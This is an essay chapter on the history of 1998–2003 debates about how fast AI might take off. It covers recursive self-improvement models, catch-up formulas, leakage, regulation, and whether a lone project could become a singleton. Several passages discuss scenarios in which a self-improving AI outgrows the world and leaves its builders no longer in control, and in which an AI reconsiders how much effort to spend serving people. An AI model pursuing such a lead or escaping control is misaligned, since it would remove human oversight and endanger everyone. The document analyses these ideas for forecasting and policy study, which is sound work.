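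The shortage of researchers is a weaker argument than it looks. If only a handful of people are trying to build a general intelligence, it will probably take longer to arrive, but whoever succeeds will have little competition, which makes a local takeoff more likely. The argument from the effectiveness of specialised systems relied on the software of 2001, and that could change once somebody built a working general system. It has since changed, and the most widely used AI systems of the 2020s are general-purpose.

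Sandberg's view of evolution had some unlikely support from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who thought the idea of a Singularity was a kind of religion. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) sided with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that if evolution has a direction, it is towards diversity. But Lanier also noticed that evolution had produced marvellous feet, fins and claws and never the wheel, which people invented. He described evolution as brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategising. If he is right, the lack of a trend in evolution is poor evidence about what engineers will do, because engineers can aim at general intelligence. The lack of a trend is also evidence about how often general intelligence appears, and little evidence about how quickly things change once it has.

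### Why general learners need more training

The bias-variance trade-off is the most technical of Sandberg's reasons. Bias is the error that remains however many examples a learner sees, because its assumptions are too simple. Variance is the error that comes from the particular examples it happened to see. A specialised learner starts with strong assumptions, so it has little left to learn and its variance is low, but its bias may never go away. A general learner assumes very little, so it can fit almost any pattern and needs many examples to tell real patterns from chance ones.

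Suppose two programs predict an ice-cream seller's daily takings from the weather. The specialist assumes that takings rise in a straight line with temperature, so it has two numbers to learn. The true relationship bends a little on very hot days, which leaves a permanent squared error of 4. The generalist has 20 numbers to learn and no bias. In ordinary curve fitting, each number adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the random day-to-day noise and n is the number of days on record. If σ² is 100, the errors (apart from the noise, which nobody can predict) are

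specialist: 4 + 200/n
generalist: 2,000/n

| Days on record | Specialist's error | Generalist's error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 | 40 |
| 450 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The seller should use the specialist for about the first fifteen months, then switch to the generalist. This supports Sandberg's view that useful specialised systems would come first. It also counts against a sudden jump from learning alone, since the generalist has to double its experience each time it halves its error.

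The last row is less helpful to him, because given enough examples the generalist wins easily. The trade-off also concerns the amount of experience a learner needs, and an AI might get through a great deal of experience in very little time. If somebody has already written down 5,000 days of takings, a computer can read them in a fraction of a second. A general learner would need years of calendar time only if it had to collect its experience at the pace of the outside world. (Very large neural networks, which nobody had in 2001, often do better than this simple formula predicts.)

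### Improving people instead of machines

Supporters of intelligence augmentation hope that people can keep up with AI by improving along with it. Voss replied that machines are easier to experiment on than people. A programmer can copy a program, change one part, run both versions on the same problems and delete the worse one, all within hours. Testing a brain implant requires a volunteer, a surgeon and years of follow-up, and the volunteer can't be restored from a backup if the implant does harm.

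Vinge had thought augmentation easier than AI. He and Voss could both be right, because Vinge was talking about the starting point and Voss about the rate of improvement. If an augmented person starts a hundred times as able as the best AI but improves by 5 per cent a year, while the AI improves by 50 per cent, the AI catches up in about thirteen years.

Kurzweil thought surgery could be avoided because, by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate wirelessly with each other. People would inject or swallow them, reprogram them at will and instruct them to leave if they didn't like the result. Nobody has built such robots, but they would overcome much of Voss's objection, because modifying a human mind would become nearly as easy as modifying a program.

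Even with the robots, the biological part of the merged mind would hardly improve. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations a second, and he expected that figure to stay the same while machines kept getting faster. If the two parts of a merged mind were equal in some year and the machine part then doubled annually, the biological part would be doing less than a thousandth of the thinking after ten years. Kurzweil still counted the result as human because it would grow out of human civilisation. That is a reasonable use of the word, but I doubt that many people who asked More's question about keeping up had that sense in mind.

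Augmentation might not be gradual either. Vinge agreed in 1998 that it might be slow to develop, but added that once it happened it might be explosive, and that it could take everyone by surprise by coming out of research that didn't seem relevant.

### Networks, firms and markets

Stiegler's alternative, which Voss objected to, was a global network that would absorb any isolated machine mind. The idea makes most sense if the network is already much more capable than the newcomer, which would then gain more by joining than by staying out. But a mind that was improving very quickly might not need anything the network offered, and one that did join could still keep its best improvements to itself. The network would have to grow about as fast as the newcomer to absorb it, so the idea depends on a fairly slow takeoff.

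Damien Sullivan argued, in one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, that firms and markets are already superhuman intelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, he wrote, yet companies make both. He described the market as an ocean of human minds in which large structures form, do a job and dissolve. One such structure had put people on the Moon, and an earlier one had fought the Second World War. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on a superhuman amount of work that others have already done.

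Sullivan concluded that the Singularity had happened, or was happening, thanks to language, money, writing and law. Linking brains directly would be revolutionary for the individuals, but it would mostly just make organisations more efficient. An economist might see only "a modest increase in GNP". Vinge remembered someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference making the same point, saying that Metaman had arrived centuries ago.

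Sullivan's example of firms is a good reason not to compare a new AI with one clever person. To outgrow the rest of the world, the AI would have to outdo Boeing, Microsoft and every university at once. But firms depend on human brains, which they cannot redesign. If everyone who worked on an eight-year space programme had thought a thousand times faster, they could have done the thinking in about three days, though they would still have had to wait for the rockets. Firms are therefore better evidence that people can live with superhuman organisations than that nothing dramatic will happen when their members are software.

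In February 2002, a subscriber who posted as Zero Powers wrote that an operating system running across a network might not be conscious, but "who cares?", as long as it performed as well as the superhuman, sentient Jupiter Brain that some people were expecting. Such a system was plausible. In *The Worldwide Computer*, Anderson and Kubiatowicz (2002) described an operating system that would span the Internet and let anyone use millions of connected PCs, though they acknowledged that it did not yet exist.

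Leitl replied that a network would not become intelligent unless someone engineered it to, and he worried more that bad security would let other people misuse it. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that accidental intelligence takes vastly more computing power than intelligence built deliberately, so a team with a local supercomputer would succeed long before an idle Internet became intelligent. He compared the accidental route to waiting 850 million years for a planet-sized heap of straw and dirty shirts to produce mice, when genetic engineering would be much faster.

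That rules out the accidental mind, but Powers wanted an AI that was clever enough to do any task he gave it and not clever enough to realise that it was cleverer than he was. Yudkowsky told him, "Ya ain't never gonna get it," arguing that doing all those tasks would require general intelligence and self-awareness. Powers deferred to his expertise but said that what he had seen so far suggested otherwise.

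By 17 February Powers was imagining how a problem-solving AI might go wrong. He reasoned that it would have a routine for looking at any picture and asking how to improve it, and that it might turn this routine on its own situation and wonder how much effort to spend on serving people. Sullivan answered that improving the picture of a rocket engine isn't the same as improving the picture of one's own place in the grand scheme of things. This distinction is important for the gradual view because if software can get very good at designing engines without trying to redesign itself, companies can go on selling better software for a long time. But people might ask it to redesign itself anyway, and the Singularity Institute was planning to do that.

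### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil offered the best-known model of a gradual path, although he expected it to end dramatically. He wrote that growth would come to look almost vertical to unenhanced humans, but that mathematically there was "no discontinuity, no rupture". One of his examples of how intermediate products improve was the price of speech recognition software. A program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while in 2000 a program that had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could follow continuous speech cost $50.

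In his simplest model, computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. The result is ordinary exponential growth. He then added a second factor, N, for the amount of money people spend on computing, which grows exponentially too, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. This gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's written solution is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential.)

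Kurzweil fitted a curve to a century of calculating machines. On this curve, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year in 2000, just over 2 in 2023 and 2.9 in 2050. He expected $1,000 to buy the power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. A transition that takes 26 years is a soft takeoff, and the curve has no sudden jump when machines match the human brain.

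Finney had suggested a similar approach in 1998, adding up the power of all human brains and all computers. He said computers would dominate the total within a few decades, and then exceed humanity's share by thousands and then millions of times. Hanson replied that even if he granted all this, it gave a doubling time of about two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years.

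However, the smooth growth in Kurzweil's model depends heavily on his assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). He called this conservative, because in reality innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. Moravec had tried alternatives in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). If each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, the equation has a true singularity. He then weakened this assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and still found a singularity.

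| Computing power as a function of knowledge | When W becomes infinite, if dW/dt = V |
|---|---|
| V = e^W | t = 1 |
| V = e^√W | t = 2 |
| V = e^(W^¼) | t = 24 |
| V = W | never |

The first three rows start from W = 0, where each has V = 1. Moravec found that only the last case, which is Kurzweil's, avoids the singularity. Eight years after the panel, Sandberg (2009) found in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, which is compatible with Moravec's result. This doesn't contradict what Sandberg had said in 2001, because his reasons then were about which systems people would build and how long those systems would take to train. But it means that anyone who relies on a smooth curve has to defend the equation behind it.

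Kurzweil's prose also seems inconsistent with his equation. He wrote that once a computer reaches the human level it "will necessarily soar past it", citing speed and easy sharing, which Yudkowsky also counted among the advantages of software. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, who would do a millennium of work in a year and use some of that work to make themselves even more intelligent. It is hard to believe that, with such scientists at work, computing would stay on the growth curve that ordinary engineers had produced in the twentieth century.

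### What might slow a takeoff down

Lanier thought enthusiasts had confused ideal computers with real ones. Real software, he wrote, is brittle. Programmers add new code on top of old code that they are afraid to change, and as the code grows, they spend more of their time making the pieces fit together. Hardware improves so quickly that they are always rushing to release the next version and have no time to make the code easier for others to work on later.

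Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, it had taken about an hour. His new laptop was faster in every way, but the job now took all night. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. Suppose a computer becomes a hundred times faster and its owner stores a hundred times as many files. If the work grows in proportion to the number of files, the job takes as long as before. If it grows with the number of files raised to the power 1.5, the computer has a thousand times as much work to do, and an hour becomes ten hours. Lanier also blamed disks, because their capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them.

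Few people on the lists disputed that software had failed to keep up with hardware, which Molloy (2000) wrote was no news. They disagreed about whether software would always lag. If it did, the outcome would be closer to no takeoff than to a soft one, and Vinge had ranked that outcome second two years earlier. Lanier's own forecast was a "planet of helpdesks", on which nearly everyone alive would work full-time keeping the computers running.

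Lanier had a more specific objection to seed AI. Some of his colleagues imagined that a neural network running on an ordinary operating system might grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the system underneath it. He answered that complex systems have layers, and that in every example we know, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

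I think Lanier missed an important counterexample. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that human culture has changed enormously, even though it is a fast layer on top of the slow layer of human genes. Lanier's rule fits germs and small web programs better than it fits systems that can understand what they are changing, such as an AI that could redesign its own software. His stronger point was that someone would first have to write the software that started the process, and that nobody had shown any sign of being able to.

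Spike Jones asked the Extropians about a different kind of obstacle in December 2001. He was bothered that Yudkowsky had apparently referred to people "in denial" of the hard takeoff, and in *how shall the singularity take off?* (Jones, 2001) he proposed looking for equations that described the alternatives. He thought the growth equation might contain a term that nobody knew about because it had been zero at all rates of progress seen so far. For example, some AIs might decide to stop or reverse the growth of AI, as some humans wanted to, and be much better at it than humans were. The result could be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real thing.

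A brake like this is easy to add to the explosive equation dy/dt = y². Suppose the true equation is

dy/dt = y² − 0.001y³.

When ability y is 1, the brake reduces growth by 0.1 per cent, too little for anybody to notice. When y reaches 1,000, it stops growth completely. So Jones was right that a force too weak to detect today could prevent an explosion from going on forever. But it would do very little to soften the takeoff. Ability reaches 500 at t = 1.005 with the brake and at t = 0.998 without it. The brake would have to become strong while AI was still fairly weak to turn a hard takeoff into a soft one.

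Molloy (2001), in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, replied within hours that the net effect would be "hard takeoff or no takeoff". He suggested that American lawsuits might be multiplying faster than inventions and could stifle them. He doubted that machines would ever turn against progress, because people are known to do so and machines are not. This was weak evidence, since no machine yet existed that could hold a view about progress. Hanson had earlier told Finney that there have always been far more new ideas than people can put into practice, and that the speed at which society absorbs changes has long been a limiting factor. That limit would slow the spread of AI through the economy, but it would do little to slow a program that was rewriting itself inside one laboratory and didn't depend on outside adoption.

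### Whether intermediate systems would prevent a jump

Everyone who argued for a gradual path expected a long series of intermediate systems, and they were right. The claim that these systems rule out a later jump needs separate support, though people sometimes argue as if the systems' existence were enough.

In 2001 Voss told Sandberg that progress on specialised systems would only delay the hard takeoff, and would meanwhile make general intelligence easier to stumble on. A team starting work after thirty years of specialised AI would have better programming tools, faster computers and working models of vision and language to borrow from. Yudkowsky's first plan also included years of commercial AI products before the jump. In a later, more extreme version, he expected the economy to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died.

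A simple example shows how steady progress can lead to a jump. Suppose whenever programmers give an AI one improvement, it finds r more by itself, each of those leads to another r, and so on. The programmers' one improvement then becomes 1/(1 − r) improvements in total. Now suppose r starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 every year.

| Year | r | Total improvements from each one the programmers make |
|---|---|---|
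| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | no limit |

For nine years companies could sell a better product each year, and r would never rise by more than its usual amount. In year 10 the AI stops needing its programmers. How fast it improves after that depends on how long each round of improvements takes. In year 11, when r is 1.05, each round produces 5 per cent more improvement than the last, so it takes about 142 rounds for the improvement per round to increase a thousandfold. With the same intermediate systems coming first, that takes six days if a round lasts an hour and nearly twelve years if it lasts a month.

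The example assumes that r keeps rising past 1, which a sceptic would dispute, so it gives no reason to expect a jump. But it does show that nine years of useful products would not be evidence against a jump. Someone who watched the last column would have some warning, because the benefit from each human improvement doubles in the final year before such improvements become unnecessary.

Intermediate systems could still make a jump less likely by strengthening everyone else. Suppose ordinary AI tools make the rest of the world a hundred times better at research but don't help the project about to take off. The project then needs between six and seven extra doublings to get equally far ahead. If it doubles its ability every year, the rest of the world gains nearly seven years, which is plenty of time to copy or regulate it. If it doubles every day, the gain is about a week. Widely available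 tools therefore offer much more protection against a slow takeoff than a fast one.

Intermediate systems might also use up the easy improvements. This is Hanson's argument about small gains, applied to a whole industry. If thousands of companies have spent decades making AI more efficient, a new system that works the same way will find few easy gains left in its own code. But Voss was thinking of a general intelligence that somebody stumbles on. If its design is very different from that of the specialised systems, the industry may never have tried most of the improvements open to it.

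## Whether one company could get there alone

Around 2001, only a handful of organisations were openly trying to build a general intelligence, and most were small and short of money. The field did not yet have thousands of AI companies that could make the easy improvements first or catch up with one that pulled far ahead.

### The organisations of 2001

Webmind Inc. of New York came closest to the company in the scenario. Ben Goertzel and five co-founders started it with seed money from the family of co-founder Lisa Pazer in early 1998, enough for about three months. A Wall Street Journal column then brought in money from its readers, as Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. Later funding came from a Chicago venture capital firm and from Andy Siciliano, a former derivatives trader who became chief executive. One of the Chicago partners told investors that if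 the thinking machine failed, they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

Goertzel wanted a program that would read the whole Internet, understand much of it and put new information back, until the network became a "global brain". He thought no one person could create such a thing, though someone could seed it. His start-up, the most ambitious in AI at the time, was therefore aiming at something closer to Vinge's distributed takeoff than to a superintelligence built inside one company.

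At the start of 2001, Webmind's team finished version 0.5 of its AI Engine, the first version in which all the modules worked together. It had more than 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings that affected each other, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. Then an overseas media company pulled out of a funding deal after eight months of negotiation, part of a replacement round fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April. Goertzel described the engine as three-quarters finished. His estimate is hard to trust, because by his own account the team had also thought it was nearly finished in 1999 and again at the end of 2000.

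Goertzel then built a successor called Novamente. In 2006 he gave a talk entitled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said there were seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). His forecast had always depended on people really trying, and no Singularity had occurred when the ten years ended in 2016.

Four other groups had similar ambitions:

- Cycorp was the company behind Lenat's Cyc, which had been going since 1984. Its goal was to write down everything a ten-year-old knows in a formal language. Goertzel thought it had little to show except a very big database, and wasn't sure how it had stayed funded, but he cited it as evidence that slow progress needn't kill an AI company.
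- Peter Voss founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001 to build a general learning system. Its best-known commercial offshoot, SmartAction, automated telephone calls for businesses.
- Hugo de Garis was trying to evolve large artificial neural networks in special hardware at Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001.
- The Singularity Institute was still working on its tools. Yudkowsky announced the formal launch of the Flare programming language on 24 July 2001, and the Flare Project listed a team of five, including him. Its overview said that Flare probably wouldn't be ready when the Institute began to code its AI, and that the prototype would have to be in Python. Flare doesn't seem to have become a usable language, and the Institute never built a seed AI.

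None of the five got close enough to show whether a company could win alone, but their outcomes do show how such efforts usually fail before that point. Webmind, for example, ran out of investors' money while its product was still too slow to use, rather than losing to a rival that had copied its ideas.

### Leitl's ceiling on complexity

In February 2002, an SL4 thread that had begun under the title "Microsoft aflare" turned to the milestones for a seed AI. One question was whether hiring more programmers gets anyone closer to building a mind. Leitl argued that there is a limit to how complex a system one person can build, and that a group's limit is not dramatically higher and can be lower if the group is large. He predicted that engineers who coded an AI explicitly would fall short, since general intelligence isn't a property of simple systems.

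This is partly because people in a team have to keep each other informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When Webmind grew about 22-fold, from six founders to a staff of 130, the number of pairs to keep in agreement grew 559-fold, from 15 to 8,385.

Samantha Atkins replied that engineers can get around this by dividing a system into parts that are each simple enough to build, provided the connections between the parts are simple enough too. If 130 people form 13 teams of ten, and only the 13 team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs who talk to each other falls from 8,385 to 663. Atkins added that the result depends heavily on who divides the system, and that good systems need a really good architect. She admitted that attempts to limit the growing burden of meetings and documents had helped only a little.

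Her reply works for a system that people know how to divide. Engineers can divide an aircraft into wings and engines because they understand what each part has to do, but in 2002 there was no agreed list of the parts of a mind. Webmind divided its engine into modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation, then spent years finding out how they interacted. By the autumn of 1999, the growing complexity had forced the team to rewrite the core from scratch.

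Goertzel answered Leitl by proposing that the AI modify something simpler than its own source code. Novamente would at first rewrite only its "schema", small programs in a high-level language that controlled its thinking. These would run about a hundred times slower than ordinary code, though he hoped to reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten. Leitl thought this was a mistake, because a system that bootstraps itself needs more resources, not fewer. Atkins sided with Goertzel, writing that people and AIs need clear tools to think with and that a compiler-like process can do the low-level optimisation later.

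Atkins also answered Leitl's prediction with "So we do a seed", meaning the programmers need to build only the starting point. This helps if the seed is below the ceiling. Self-improving software may have ceilings of its own, a subject Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

Leitl's prediction has held up well. He made an exception for "stochastic/noisy/evolutionary methods", which would include the training of today's neural networks, and nobody has written a general intelligence by hand. But the ceiling is a poor argument against a lone winner. If a thousand programmers can't build anything much more complex than ten can, a giant company can't beat a small one just by hiring more of them, and rivals can't catch up with a small leader that way either. An Extropians post of November 2002 asked what was wrong with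 how Microsoft made software, so its author at least didn't assume that the largest software company would be the best at making it.

### Money, suppliers and borrowed knowledge

J. R. Molloy thought wealth would decide who led. In December 2001, he told Spike Jones that the very rich "nerds" in his neighbourhood would have the first chance to decide how the transition to AI should go. Molloy quoted Kim Cosmos: "When you can buy intelligence, alliances are more important than ability." He also suggested that the law might appropriate AI, in which case the outcome would depend on jurisdiction.

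Webmind's history supports him up to a point. The company failed when its investors left, and Goertzel wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as makers of new computer chips sometimes could. But money was useful only if it went to someone who knew what to build, and most of the early investors couldn't judge that. Money is likely to matter most once the method is known and the remaining problem is paying for a bigger version.

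A company could stop depending on investors if its AI could earn money directly. Webmind tried this with a program that read the news and predicted the financial markets, but it got only as far as a small fund. Goertzel reported good test results, but hardly anyone believed him, because so many frauds and self-deceived people sell such systems. A program that beat the market could have financed its own expansion without any customers, which is perhaps the simplest way to turn a lead in intelligence into a lead in everything else.

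Money also buys things a project can't make for itself. Webmind used other people's computers, linguists' databases of grammar, and a half-finished reasoning system that its first paid employee, Pei Wang, had brought with him. This fits Hanson's 1998 point that growth is social, since a company improves partly by absorbing what everyone else has learned. Hanson and Yudkowsky's later debate includes Hanson's chapter "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency).

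This dependence slows a leader less if it can find substitutes. Suppose a project could double its ability every week except that it needs better chips, and chipmakers take two years to double chip performance. If every gain in ability requires an equal gain in chips, the project's ability will double every two years, like everyone else's. If the project can make up for old chips by writing better code, the wait for new ones will barely slow it down. People who expected a seed AI to take off on the machines it already had assumed the second case.

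### Insight, copying and a compounding lead

Goertzel, who himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", described the usual basis for a hard takeoff as a radical insight into AI design, followed by a favourable run of self-improvement in one system. If the field needs only one more idea, a small team that finds it could overtake organisations a thousand times its size. The team wouldn't need a factory or a large staff, and its rivals wouldn't know which idea they lacked.

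A company that depends on an insight can easily have it stolen. In the month Webmind closed, one of its Brazilian engineers rewrote the most critical parts of the engine's thinking in about 5,000 lines of code, compared with 750,000 for the whole system. Goertzel said they had needed years of research to know what to write. If the new code had worked, a departing employee could have taken the result of three years' work by 130 people on a floppy disk.

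A single insight can give one company a lasting lead only if it is decisive and hard to pass on. Yudkowsky's example of general relativity would qualify. A large collection of small tricks is harder to steal than one insight, because no single person knows all of them. But it takes longer to collect, so the leader is less likely to pull away suddenly.

A company that built an AI engineer could expand its staff by copying it. Webmind spent three years finding and training its staff in several countries, whereas the copies would cost little more than their hardware and would already know the project. But a rival that stole the program could make the same copies. The race would then depend on who had more computers, and a small company would probably lose.

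The remaining advantage is that a lead can compound. An ordinary firm with a head start can use its extra profits to hire more people, but they are no cleverer than its rivals' employees, so it can't count on its lead growing. A project that was strongly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense would keep widening the gap even if its rivals worked just as hard.

### How long it would take to catch up with the world

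A simple formula shows how much difference the growth rates make. Let a project start with a share s of the world's research capacity. Its capacity doubles every d years, and everyone else's doubles every D years. Taking the world's capacity as 1 at the start, the project has

s × 2^(t/d)

after t years, and the rest of the world has 2^(t/D). (If s is small, it makes no difference whether "the world" includes the project.) The two are equal after

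T = log₂(1/s) / (1/d − 1/D) years.

The top of the fraction is the number of doublings the project is behind. The bottom is how many doublings it gains each year.

The world had between five and six million full-time researchers in the early 2000s, so a share of one millionth is five or six people, about the size of the Flare team. They are 20 doublings behind the rest of the world. The catch-up times below assume that the rest of the world doubles every 15 years, or grows a little under 5 per cent a year.

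| Project's doubling time (d) | Starting with one millionth | Starting with one thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 21 years | 11 years |
| 5 years | 150 years | 75 years |
| 10 years | 600 years | 300 years |
| 15 years | never | never |

Starting a thousand times larger halves the time a project needs to reach superintelligence, but doubling its ability every week instead of every year makes it arrive more than fifty times sooner. This is why Yudkowsky could seriously consider a takeoff from a basement. If a seed AI doubled its ability every week, it would hardly matter whether the Singularity Institute or Microsoft built it.

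Such a pace is hard to keep up for 20 doublings in a row. Webmind went from six people to 130 within about three years, so its staff doubled about every eight months. At that rate, it would have employed every researcher in the world by about 2011. Small companies often grow this fast for a while because they draw people and money from a much larger economy, but they slow down as they begin to use up the supply. To outgrow the world, a project would have to keep growing from its own resources long after most companies have levelled off.

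However, assuming a constant doubling time is too pessimistic if the lead compounds as Yudkowsky expected. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, 20 doublings take less than nine years.

### Leaks, imitation and trade

In the formula, d and D are independent, and most of the disagreement about a lone winner is over whether that is true. Anything the rest of the world learns from the leader shortens D.

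Suppose half of the leader's advantage in growth leaks out, so that everyone else's growth rate rises halfway to the leader's. The time the leader needs to catch up with the rest of the world combined then doubles, from 20 weeks to 40 for a project that doubles every week. If 90 per cent leaks out, catching up takes ten times as long as with no leakage, or nearly four years for the same project. The rest of the world would itself be doubling about every eight days, and would double 180 times before the leader caught up. About half that many doublings would turn one kilogram into the mass of Jupiter. Everyone would run into physical limits long before then, so the leader would never get ahead of the rest combined.

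A rival that copies everything the leader does, but six months late, will always be as capable as the leader was six months ago, so the leader's advantage depends on how fast it is improving. If the leader's capability doubles every year, it is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, compared with 67 million times if it doubles every week. With a hundred such rivals, the leader exceeds all of them together only if its capability doubles in less than about four weeks.

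Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote in an SL4 message of 26 May 2003 that there was some chance the first intelligent machines would be hidden from the public, but probably not for long. He expected people to build them in a wealthy, open society like the United States, where there are plenty of whistleblowers and exciting news gets out. He also thought that an AI with good values would bring about the Singularity openly.

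This is a reasonable argument about news, but a rival needs more than news to catch up. The Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people in an open society and stayed secret from most of the public for about three years, but Soviet spies obtained its designs. Even with those designs, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A four-year lead would be short if AI capability doubled every few years, but decisive if it doubled every month.

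Webmind kept its design only partly secret. Goertzel, Wang and colleagues published the opening chapters of *Digital Intuition* as a general overview of the design, and showed the full manuscript only to selected people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. When the company closed, its staff took what they knew with them, and some of those on American work visas faced being sent back to Novosibirsk or Tbilisi. Goertzel later became the Singularity Institute's director of research, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a biographical page. The field was small, and people carried ideas between projects even when documents stayed confidential.

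Trade narrows the gap in a different way. A company that sells its AI makes its customers better at research, including customers who are working on AI themselves. If it refuses to sell, it goes without their money and products and grows more slowly. Suppose an isolated project doubles every three years while the world doubles every 15, so that the project draws level with the world after 75 years. If it trades freely, it might double every year and the world every two years, and it would draw level after 40. On these made-up numbers, the leader does better by trading, even though it gives away much of its advantage. Its rivals also do far better, becoming about a million times more capable in those 40 years.

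### Regulation and the singleton

Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, and he saw three possible policies. The first was to prohibit it, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in Wired in April 2000. Hibbard thought this was technically impossible and that people would want the benefits too much. The second was to allow it without regulation, which he said was the position of the Singularity Institute and most SL4 members. He put the probability that this would produce unsafe AI close to 1, because even well-meaning institutions might compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons. The third was regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

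Hibbard argued that regulation wouldn't let an outlaw win by slowing down the honest projects, because the outlaw would have to hide its large computers, skilled designers and network access. Governments could also spend far more. The American federal budget was about $2.3 trillion, and he imagined a public project for safe AI on a comparable scale once voters had seen intelligent machines. In the formula, hiding makes the outlaw's d longer, and public money makes everyone else's D shorter. He had no good answer for countries that didn't regulate, beyond hoping that democracies would cooperate and stay richer.

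Hibbard knew that this plan needed time. He expected real intelligence to be decades away and the Singularity to come years or decades after that, partly because a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience before it could use its intelligence well. He conceded that anyone who expected the Singularity to come too fast for governments to react needn't worry about regulation, since regulation would come too late. By the catch-up formula, a project that doubles every year reaches 1 per cent of the rest of the world's capacity about seven years before it draws level, which gives governments time to pass laws. If the project doubles every week, they have less than seven weeks.

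Drawing level would not by itself make the leader a singleton. The leader would also have to want to become one, and it would have to stop everyone else from catching up or resisting. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to establish a world government. It had few bombs at first, and owning a bomb didn't help it build the next one faster, so a self-improving AI might have a much larger first-mover advantage. But the American case shows that a leader can have a dangerous lead for years and not use it to take control before others catch up.

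The company might not make the decisions, either. In Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, the seed AI improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". If that happened and the AI also outgrew the rest of the world, there might be a singleton, but the Institute that built the AI would no longer be in control.

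## How the arguments were restated after 2006

The speed of a takeoff would determine whether governments had years or weeks to respond, and in 2003 neither side had a convincing way to estimate it. Over the next two decades, the argument moved from mailing lists to journals, blogs and economic models. In most of the models, the result depends largely on one quantity, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about earlier versions of several of these quantities in 1998.

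### Hall's community of scientists

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall started from what AI researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the belief that a program could go on improving itself without limit. He noted that fifty years of attempts, including Lenat's AM and EURISKO, had all stalled. He asked whether there is some level of ability above which a learner never gets stuck, and whether humans have reached it.

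Hall doubted that an individual mind could improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and people don't experience runaway self-improvement either. A fast learner also needs strong assumptions about what it will find, which is close to Sandberg's point about specialists, and those assumptions can trap it. The scientific community, however, doesn't seem to have an upper limit on how far it can improve. Its members start from different assumptions, so when most of them are stuck, someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, may be working from the right ones. Hall concluded that anyone who could build one human-level machine could build a scientific community of them, and that such a community could improve without limit.

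This made him expect a slower takeoff. He put the IQ that a research scientist needs at about 140, and suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done. Engineers would first have to raise AIs to the level of scientists and then run many of them together. By his estimate, only the top ten or so supercomputers of the time could run even one human-level mind, and those machines were expensive and busy. He expected the early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

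Hall's argument therefore depends on how many research-grade minds a project can run. By his own figures, this would cause only a limited delay. He calculated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times faster and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. A laboratory that could barely afford one mind at first could then afford the equivalent of a thousand. So Hall gave a good reason for a takeoff to start some years after human-level AI, but not much reason for it to be slow after that. He was also wrong about the order in which AI would master jobs, since writing code was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well.

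In *Engineering Utopia* (2008), Hall attacked the overnight scenarios more directly. He thought many of them were circular because they assumed the AI started with the superhuman abilities that the process was supposed to produce. He argued that a young AI would do better to specialise in what it did best and buy everything else on the market, where other people's work kept improving the products.

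Suppose an AI can do the work of ten engineers and the chip industry employs 100,000. If the AI designs its own chips, it will soon fall behind everyone who buys the industry's chips. It does better to sell translations and buy chips, because it then benefits from the work of all 100,000 engineers. This applies Hanson's argument that growth is social to the AI's own choices, and it is convincing as long as the AI can do the work of only ten engineers. An AI that can do the work of a million has much less to gain from trade.

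### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their debate in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden runaway improvement.

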